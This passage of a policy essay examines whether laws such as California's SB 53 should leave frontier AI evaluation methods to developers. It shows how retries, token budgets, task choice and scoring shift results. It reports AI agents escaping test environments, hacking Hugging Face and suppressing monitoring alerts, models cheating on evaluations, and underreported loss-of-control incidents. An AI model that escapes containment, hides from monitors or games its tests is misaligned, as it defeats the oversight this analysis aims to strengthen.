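Critics can reply that a developer who knows its model well may still not want to find out that it is dangerous. Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. The California report, quoted in *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, warns that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", especially its risks. For example, an outside group, SecureBio, flagged the weak refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

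Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests do not match the public's, and they conclude that regulators must watch developers closely. They suggest requiring a safety case before each release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators could bring in independent experts to judge it, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices.

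The weakest point in this case is its reliance on officials having the skill to judge developers' methods. In 2024 Schuett and colleagues assumed that regulators "already have or will soon have some of the expertise". Where regulators lack it, they cannot tell good methods from bad ones, and the argument from expertise for leaving the methods to developers fails.

### Differing practice produces evidence

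The Carnegie report describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. An open-ended duty to evaluate is meant to get around this by producing the evidence that later rules need. Nobody yet knows which evaluation methods are best, and Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Companies that are free to choose their methods will choose different ones, and if they must also disclose what they did, legislators can compare the approaches and turn the better ones into rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the disclosures as "information infrastructure" for future policy.

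Companies do choose differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while other companies concentrate on catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic set different thresholds on the same virology problems. OpenAI published its troubleshooting score both with and without refusals counted as successes, so readers can see how much that choice mattered. A rule requiring one way of counting might have hidden the difference.

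Variety in methods, however, teaches little unless somebody can compare the results. When two companies run different tests, with different effort, on different models, a gap between their scores could come from any of the three. Nobody can check the scores against the true answer either, because that would mean letting a novice try to build a weapon. The public summaries that SB 53 requires can leave out how the developer elicited the model's abilities, which is often what a reader most needs to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone cannot solve this, because many key details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expert judgement to interpret.

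Defenders can answer that the law should leave testing methods open but specify what companies must report. Schuett and colleagues want reporting duties to be "quite specific", because it is fairly clear what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Bommasani and colleagues add incident reporting, which gives a partial check on the evaluations, since harm that a developer's tests had ruled out shows that the tests were wrong. On this view, SB 53's thin summaries are a flaw that a legislature could fix without prescribing any tests.

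California's first year under the law partly fits the prediction, since an open-ended duty came first and proposals for firmer rules followed. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's office announced recommendations that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and that independent testing be compulsory during training, development and deployment. But the office attributes the change to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and to worries about AI designing its own successors. The announcement is therefore better evidence for reporting incidents than for letting each company test in its own way.

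### A company's own promises become binding

Companies had already written safety frameworks voluntarily, some of them in technical detail that no legislature would have attempted. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. This makes enforceable the promises written by the people who know the models best. A company can also update its framework when methods improve, so the obligation need not become outdated as a statute would. Bailey lists holding developers to their safety commitments among the benefits of these laws, and Brookings calls SB 53 an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into "public accountability".

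A company that knows a court may read its framework has a reason to write it vaguely, since vague promises are harder to breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify. Even a precise promise is of little use if nobody checks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made that complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

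Some companies have written more rather than less. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though it judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Legislators can also require more detail, as New York's did, and the Carnegie report treats the level of detail as a choice that California still has to make. The argument works only for promises precise enough to break, so somebody has to set a minimum level of precision. That rule would apply to the framework and could leave the choice of tests open.

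### The verification half

Each of these replies relies on someone outside the company being able to check its work, and the doctrine's proponents ask for this explicitly. Schuett and colleagues advise starting with principles on the condition that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments "urgently" build up their own expertise. The third parties would run their own tests for dangerous abilities and audit whether companies had followed their safety policies. Bommasani and colleagues ask for third-party evaluations, legal protection for the evaluators, and safeguards for whistleblowers. The Carnegie report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

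Schuett and colleagues think a more rule-heavy approach might be better if three conditions all held: adequate safety measures existed and policymakers could write them down, universities or others could develop such measures about as well as the companies, and legal certainty was a key aim. In 2024 they did not think all three conditions held.

California's laws so far rely more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026), a forum post, describes two recent laws. SB 813 sets up government-approved auditors, but developers can choose whether to use them, and the criteria for approving them are not due until May 2027. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The November recommendations would make outside checks compulsory if the legislature adopted them.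 A law that leaves methods to developers without compulsory outside checks is therefore weaker than the kind these authors defend, and its failures would not show that their argument is wrong.

### The case for no duty yet

Others share the doubts about prescriptive rules but would not require any evaluations for now. CSIS reports that the US federal government, worried that regulation will slow AI development, has opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier models.

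One reason to leave the methods open is that companies already cooperate. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites NIST's voluntary guidelines and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements with most frontier developers to test models before launch. On this view, a licensing system would harm the industry and add little safety.

Another argument is that government can regulate the use of AI more easily than its development. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) argues that regulating domestic uses is feasible and already under way, but that development takes place at a global frontier where the usual regulatory tools are weaker. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, published by AEI, Howell (2026) makes the milder claim that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing frontier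 models, and that developers should not have to manage risk alone.

Another argument is the general one against regulating early. Frazier's *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for reserving new governance for clear market failures or cases where uncertainty about the rules is blocking important development. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) argues that, for regulation in general, compliance costs keep new firms out and so protect established ones.

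The cost argument is weaker against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Schuett and colleagues think a market failure already exists, because a developer profits from releasing a model early while other people bear much of the harm if it proves dangerous. They therefore expect developers to spend too little on safety. If they are right, there is reason to prefer even a loose duty to voluntary testing, since a company can leave a voluntary agreement when a test becomes inconvenient.

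## The case that open-ended duties become box-ticking

Critics of open-ended duties answer that a company has no need to leave an arrangement if it writes the terms. Gallagher makes this case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks how AI companies change or break their published safety policies. Gallagher argues that if companies write their own rules and judge whether they have kept them, the rules will weaken even if nobody is negligent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's November 2025 memo and two January 2026 pieces from Stanford Law School make similar criticisms of SB 53.

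The argument is that a company choosing its own test has a reason to pick a weak one, because a bad result would cost it money, and competition increases the loss. A regulator without a benchmark cannot call a weak test unlawful. Over time, officials and courts come to treat whatever companies do as what the law requires.

### The incentive to find nothing

When a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards, delay the release or withhold the model, all at its own expense. If a weak test misses the capability, most of the harm falls on other people.

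Suppose a model has a dangerous ability with probability p, and that spending c on extra elicitation raises by Δ the chance that testing reveals the ability if the model has it. Discovering the ability costs the company L, mainly through delay and extra safeguards, but finding out in time saves it S, for example by avoiding lawsuits and lost customers. The extra work pays for itself only if pΔ(S − L) > c. If L is larger than S, the company has no financial reason to test harder even when testing is free. The public would want the company to count the harm to everybody, which may be far larger than S.

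Competition raises L because a delay hurts a company more when its rivals keep releasing models. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework could have obliged the company to slow down alone. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, as saying that this version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such promises once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

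Open-ended duties can become box-ticking even when no one acts in bad faith. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) describes developers who plan evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch, and who cut the time for adversarial testing when competition is strong. Its conclusion that self-evaluation is "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety goes too far, since a bad incentive makes thorough testing less likely but not impossible.

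OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High, and Anthropic applied its lower-threshold safeguards to Mythos 5.1 without being sure that the model needed them. But L was fairly small for those decisions because both companies already had safeguards of that kind. L is much larger at the next thresholds up, which both companies concluded their models did not reach. The incentive argument predicts this pattern, but an honest tester would reach the same conclusions if the models really were below those thresholds.

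### What a regulator can object to

A law could correct the incentive by punishing weak tests, but officials would need some way to show that a test was weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that under SB 53 a company could state in its published framework, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The company would then have to follow that framework, which would require almost nothing of it. It could also drop a stricter commitment by publishing an updated policy. If it found a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 would not require it to reduce that risk.

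Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* says that SB 53 does not define an adequate assessment, require particular testing methods, or ban developers from releasing a model that fails their own tests. The vetoed SB 1047 would have banned deploying models that failed defined safety tests. The essay argues that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented Chernobyl but "would have created an appearance of regulatory oversight".

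That list is more useful than the scores in the companion piece, Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, which rates SB 53 against ten principles and finds no more than "partial" alignment with any. Some of the principles, such as documenting where training data came from, have little to do with testing for catastrophic risk. The essay also lists three main obligations in SB 53 but omits the duty to comply with one's own framework, which is the main counterargument to the charge that the law only requires companies to describe things.

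Disclosure can still work if readers punish bad practice, for instance when investors withdraw money or customers leave. According to the Stanford essay, this is unlikely, since financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. Disclosure was not enough in those cases, but it may still have helped. The bigger difficulty with AI evaluations is that most readers cannot recognise a bad one.

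Officials also struggle to challenge weak evaluations. One who objects that ten attempts at a hacking task were too few will have to say how many would have been enough, and the company's experts can reply that nobody agrees. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls the science of evaluating frontier models "nascent". Defenders of open-ended duties suggest comparing companies, so that officials can point to one that made a thousand attempts when another made only ten. This works if at least one company is thorough, but not if competition pushes all of them towards ten.

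Gallagher agrees with the defenders that legislators probably should not write technical standards. The objection is to letting the regulated companies write them instead.

### How a company's practice becomes the meaning of the law

The last step in the argument comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations have many departments, policies and procedures with little connection to their daily work because society considers these structures proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. When the official structure conflicts with practical needs, organisations "decouple" the two, keeping the structure on display while the work goes on separately.

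Inspections would expose the gap between an organisation's formal policies and its actual work, so organisations keep inspections to a minimum or make them ceremonial. Outsiders often cooperate. Meyer and Rowan describe accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies that accept credentials and vague goals at face value.

The theory fits best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are much harder to discredit. A safety evaluation is more like the graduate, since a careless test and a careful one can both produce the result "below threshold". Meyer and Rowan also observe that using an accepted technique "avoids claims of negligence", whether or not it works.

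They offered these ideas as propositions for other researchers to test, and took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly. They also did not regard the display as fraud, since people who publicly commit to a procedure may work harder behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, argues that people demand more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful side effects. In AI testing, this could favour question sets that produce a score over weeks of open-ended probing that produce only notes, even when the probing would reveal more. Critics of this idea include Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, accepts that auditing can also add value.

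Lauren Edelman's work on American employment law explains how such displays can change the law itself. The Civil Rights Act bans workplace discrimination in very general terms, so employers had to work out what compliance looked like. Many set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside companies and eventually in the courts. Lawyers and judges tended to infer that an employer did not discriminate merely because it had the procedures. The researchers call this legal endogeneity, because the regulated organisations end up supplying the law's content.

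Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) sets out the theory in full. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec identifies three factors in it that encourage symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt procedures that satisfy the law but change little. The factors are ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. Article 55 and SB 53 are both vague about testing, and nobody can easily measure whether an evaluation has prevented a catastrophe. Companies are also starting to employ such professionals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, finds many organisations setting up responsible-AI roles, committees and internal reviews, and warns that these can turn into symbolic compliance. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), an interview study of AI ethics staff, concludes that AI policy is already subject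 to legal endogeneity.

The AI laws also give companies, from the start, some of the influence over legal standards that employers gained only as judges decided many cases. Under SB 53, the state holds each company to the framework that the company itself wrote. The EU's Code of Practice asks for the "state of the art", a standard that the regulated companies heavily influence.

The comparison with employment law has limits. American judges got used to the same defence after hearing it from a great many employers. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and California has a single enforcer, so courts will have fewer chances to get used to it. A regulator that deals with the same few companies every month still could.

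### Whether an empty evaluation is worse than none

Some critics go further and argue that a worthless evaluation does more harm than no evaluation, because it reassures people. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but people take as evidence of broader safety. Benchmark scores can then become the justification for releasing a model.

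In the earlier example, a clean result from a weak test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous only from 20% to about 18%. A reader who mistook the test for a strong one would put the chance at about 2%, underestimating the risk more than sevenfold. Someone who had seen no test would have stayed at 20%, close to the correct figure of about 18%.

Whether an empty evaluation does harm depends on what its reader would otherwise have done. An official who would order extra safeguards for any risk above 10% won't order them if the evaluation leads them to wrongly put the risk below that. If the official has no power to order anything, the mistaken figure matters less. So the danger is greater in the EU, where the AI Office can act on what it learns, than in California. Legislators might also relax once a testing law is in force, but about a year after California passed SB 53, the governor's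 office was recommending compulsory independent testing, largely because of incidents the law had not prevented.

The other part of the claim is that paperwork protects the company in court. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, legal scholars have shown that courts may treat a company's procedures as evidence of due diligence even when its underlying practices have not changed.

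An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have written a similar protection into law. According to PPC Land, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. A merely negligent developer would therefore escape liability by publishing two documents, and neither condition sets a standard for the testing behind them.

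The law professor Gabriel Weil, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 offered "near total protection" in exchange for a "very weak requirement". OpenAI supported the bill and said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Other experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic backed a different one. In July 2026 Illinois instead enacted a law that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), has substantially the same core requirements as California's and New York's. SB 3444 is evidence that a leading developer would welcome such a shield, but not that current laws provide one.

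### What paper duties leave behind

Defenders reply that duties which begin as paperwork create staff, records and public promises that later constrain the company. The staff can matter even when the structure is partly for show. *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that AI ethics professionals sometimes have enough power to introduce new practices and change products, though it warns against relying on them without firm regulation. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman, argues that turning legal duties into management procedures is not always harmful. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might work. For AI evaluations, one plausible condition is that staff have the time and access to run tests that could embarrass their employer. The EU's Code asks for both, while SB 53 leaves them to the developer.

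A lawsuit against OpenAI offers some evidence that records can hurt a company later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites its disclosures, including one that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

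*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is easier to prove when a company's own records contain warning signs. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

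Critics can use the same case. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now says the state should have kept to the broader original bill. Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices in general, and public-nuisance law. The court has not yet ruled. The suit also followed an attack with an identifiable victim. If a company's weak test misses a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, a prosecutor may have nothing to investigate until someone uses it.

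Liability can still improve testing by raising S, the amount a company saves by finding a danger early. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation, adds little to S. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could be far larger.

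Lawsuits can discourage thorough testing if they rely on what companies have disclosed. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes what goes wrong gives a prosecutor more evidence than one that tests lightly and finds nothing. Liability will encourage thorough testing only if courts also punish companies for failing to look for problems.

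## How far a developer's choices can change the result

To punish a company for not testing thoroughly enough, a court or regulator would have to show that more thorough testing would have changed the result. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it often would, though the size of the change varies greatly between tests. Many of these experiments come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which sells no models and so has less reason than a developer to want a low score. But because its job is testing models, it has some interest in showing that testing needs more money.

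### One model under two protocols

Giving a model more tries at a task can be enough to move its result across a capability threshold. The illustrative example below assumes that the tries are independent and have the same chance of success.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of tries, and a tester gives it 20 tries. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 will fail, and the tester may then conclude that the model can't do the task. But 20 failures in a row only rule out success rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, because a model with a 14% success rate would still fail all 20 tries about 5% of the time.

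People who misuse a model can also try more than once. If each try has a 5% chance of success, a user who makes ten tries has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the true rate were 14%, that chance would be 78%. To be 95% confident that a user who makes ten tries has less than a 20% chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 135 tries without a success.

Suppose the developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 20% or more on a large set of such tasks. If the model gets one try at each task, it scores about 5% and the safeguards aren't required. If it gets ten tries and the developer counts a task as solved when any of them works, it scores about 40% and they are. Both scores are accurate, so a framework that sets a threshold but not the number of tries lets the developer pick either.

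Tries are rarely independent. A model that lacks one essential fact will fail the thousandth try for the same reason as the first, so the formula overstates how much an attacker gains by trying again. If the model or its user learns from each failure, the formula understates the gain.

The number of attempts can change an evaluation's result. In April 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed it three times. A tester who made only one attempt would probably have recorded a failure. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

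### Test design

A developer's choice of questions can affect an evaluation's result more than the choice of model. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, a set of human-written questions that test whether a chatbot will disclose that it is an AI. The institute put them to 17 text models and 6 speech models and classified each answer as disclosure, evasion or a claim to be human. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, compared with 10–18% for the choice of model. A tester using a narrow set of questions could therefore make the same model look honest or evasive, depending on which questions it chose.

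RealityTest measures how a model tends to behave. A test of ability, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a program, may depend less on wording, but it depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks. Two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show this. In every run that finished, the model broke into the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, used real software and hardware instead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite, the top category.

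A reader might conclude from AISI's result alone that the model could break into anything, or from the Elite result alone that it was well short of the best human hackers. Neither test is wrong, because breaking into a small network and finding unknown flaws in real products are different tasks, and a safety framework that refers to "advanced cyber capability" covers both.

In Irregular's results, GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% on Easy, 15% on Medium and 17% on Hard. The difficulty labels evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models. A developer that wrote its threshold as "solves hard challenges" would be relying on an ordering that may not hold for its own model.

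Could a regulator say which test a company should have used? Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, took up that question after workshops at the European AI Office, where several of them work, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They compared three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software:

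- HonestCyberEval shows the model the stretch of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run.
- BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but testers have to set up several systems.
- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically firmer. It appears to cost the most.

Mougan and colleagues found reason to use each of the three, because each offers something the other two can't provide more cheaply. They say choosing between them takes a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". EU law also requires the AI Office's demands to be proportionate, so the Office can't insist on the most expensive test every time.

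HonestCyberEval suggests starting with the cheap test and moving to a harder one only if the model does well. Its hints make the task easier than it would be for a real attacker, so a model that fails is unlikely to succeed without them. Success with the hints is much weaker evidence of what the model could do unaided.

### Elicitation

The best measurements of elicitation concern how much work a model may do before the test stops. Testers count this work in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and cap it to keep the test affordable. Raising the cap made little difference for older models because they got stuck early and stayed stuck.

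For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and about 8% of its tasks were solved only between 10 million and 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so testers could not tell from the results where to stop. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a threshold.

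The cost of a single attempt doesn't explain much of the shortfall. Runs at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total, but it is still small for a company that spends billions on computing.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work beyond hacking. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same tools and instructions on five public tests. Each model did ten runs of every task. It could submit up to 999 answers, and when its context window filled up, it could summarise its earlier work and continue. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was right after submitting it. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above what published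 results typically allow and, separately, the gain from allowing more than one answer.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain from budget (points) | Score with repeated answers, relative to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.71× |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 1.11× |
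| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.19× |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.27× |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 1.40× |

A bigger token budget added about 12 points on average on two of the tests and almost nothing on the other three. On both tests that improved, the spread between models was nearly as large as the gain, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget hardly changed the score, but letting the model answer again raised it by 40%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that doubling the token budget on HealthBench brought no improvement, without having tested the setting that did raise the score.

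The size of a gain also depends on its starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that increasing the token budget from 1 million to 10 million raised scores on the two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only about one point or less on the same tests because they measured from the top of the range that testers already use. A company could cite these small gains to argue that more effort is pointless, but that would be true only if its own budget were already near the top of that range.

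Repeated answers added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether its answers were right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Which setting is fairer depends on the attacker. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice growing a virus may wait weeks for an ambiguous result. In biology, a developer therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold feedback, which also lowers the score.

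Small token budgets understate the abilities of new models the most, and new models are the laws' main concern. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the most capable models on AISI's hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a framework set its threshold at a full day of expert work, such a model would fall below it at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one. The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, since AISI's trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

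The number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. So far AISI has checked the relationship between tokens and human time only for hacking and software tasks, and the data vary widely around the trend.

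Tools can change a result as much as tokens can. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked nine American and nine Chinese models by how far each could get through a network intrusion alone, deliberately giving them no supporting software. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the end. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking disappeared once a cheap tool was added. Criminals have no reason to leave out the tool, though Booz Allen's question of what a model can do by itself was reasonable. Testing without tools would favor a developer whose model ranked near the bottom, because the model would look less dangerous. The EU Code would exclude such a test in most scenarios, because it requires evaluators to match the tools of likely attackers.

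A determined attacker could probably achieve larger gains than these. McFadyen and colleagues used only simple techniques because they wanted to find the minimum gain to expect, and they didn't retrain any model. Bengio and colleagues count further training for particular tasks among the sources of recent improvements in AI, and someone who stole a model could train it this way too.

A developer with a modest budget has a good defence if it can show that its score had stopped rising with extra spending. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, regards a raw score as good enough when extra spending barely changes it. If scores keep rising with spending, the measure has to account for the spending.

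### Interpretation

How a developer scores completed runs can change the result. McFadyen and colleagues first counted a run as successful if any of the model's answers was correct. They then rescored the same transcripts from the runs without feedback, counting only the first answer or only the last. This is closer to ordinary use, where nobody is there to pick out the right answer. Scores fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

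Developers face a similar choice with The Last Ones. A system card could report Mythos Preview's ten attempts as "solved", as a 30% success rate, or as an average of 22 out of 32 steps (69%). The choice is starker for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half the steps on average but would score zero if only finished attacks were reported. Whether half an attack is dangerous depends on who is using the model, since a skilled criminal might be able to do the rest.

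Small samples can mislead readers who compare models. Some models on that network had ten attempts at the largest budget and others had five. A model with a 30% chance of finishing each attempt would fail all five about one time in six, and would then look clearly weaker than an equally capable model.

According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the main figure in the institute's pre-release tests is the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in a set number of tries. Two models with the same figure may behave differently during the tasks. For instance, one may be more inclined to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. Bugs in the test software can also distort the figure without anyone noticing.

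Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. When a model gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test software, an evaluator can reject the success because the model didn't do the task, or count it because breaking the test software is itself a kind of hacking. Both decisions are defensible, but counting the success gives a higher score, so a developer that decides after seeing the scores can choose the result it prefers.

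Consulting experts doesn't settle such questions, because they can disagree, as Anthropic's chemists did over Mythos 5.1. Mougan and colleagues conclude that when the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, somebody has to make a value judgement about whether the remaining differences between tests matter. At present the developer usually makes that judgement, and outsiders can seldom check why its thresholds differ from its rivals'.

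### What the Zero Energy result means

These difficulties remain even when the tester is independent, careful and open about its methods. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published its results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. A security firm helped to design it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its defences. Earlier networks of this kind included a deliberately weak route for the model to find, but this one did not. The models' only instruction was to take control of the research division's Windows systems.

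AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks.

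The conditions of the test complicate the result, and most of them made the task easier than a real attack would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team and no person or AI responding to the attack.
- The testers had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
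- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router error matters most because the institute had set out to test whether a model could get from outside the network to its centre, and the error removed part of that route. The models still had to defeat the protected systems without a planted flaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed despite having the same advantage. The result is therefore good evidence that ability jumped between the two generations, but weaker evidence of how either new model would do against the network as designed.

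AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the models could also improve the results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. These differences could make a real network easier or harder to break into. The test therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the models could do to a real company.

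The token budget would have mattered here too. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Unless the model had used fewer tokens under a tighter limit, the 50-million cap from the institute's March experiments would have cut off at least six of the twelve successful runs, lowering the score from 100% to 50% or less with no change to the model or the network.

Small choices about counting can also change the result. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record excludes runs that didn't finish, and a tester who counted those as failures would report a lower figure. Even after twelve successes in twelve runs, a tester can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 78%.

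According to Constantin, AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach the Critical threshold for hacking, the highest in OpenAI's framework. If the two had disagreed, OpenAI could have pointed to the missing defenders and the router error, and AISI to the tools and budget it hadn't tried. A regulator could not have used a requirement for "state of the art" methods to decide which was right.

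### Models that recognise a test

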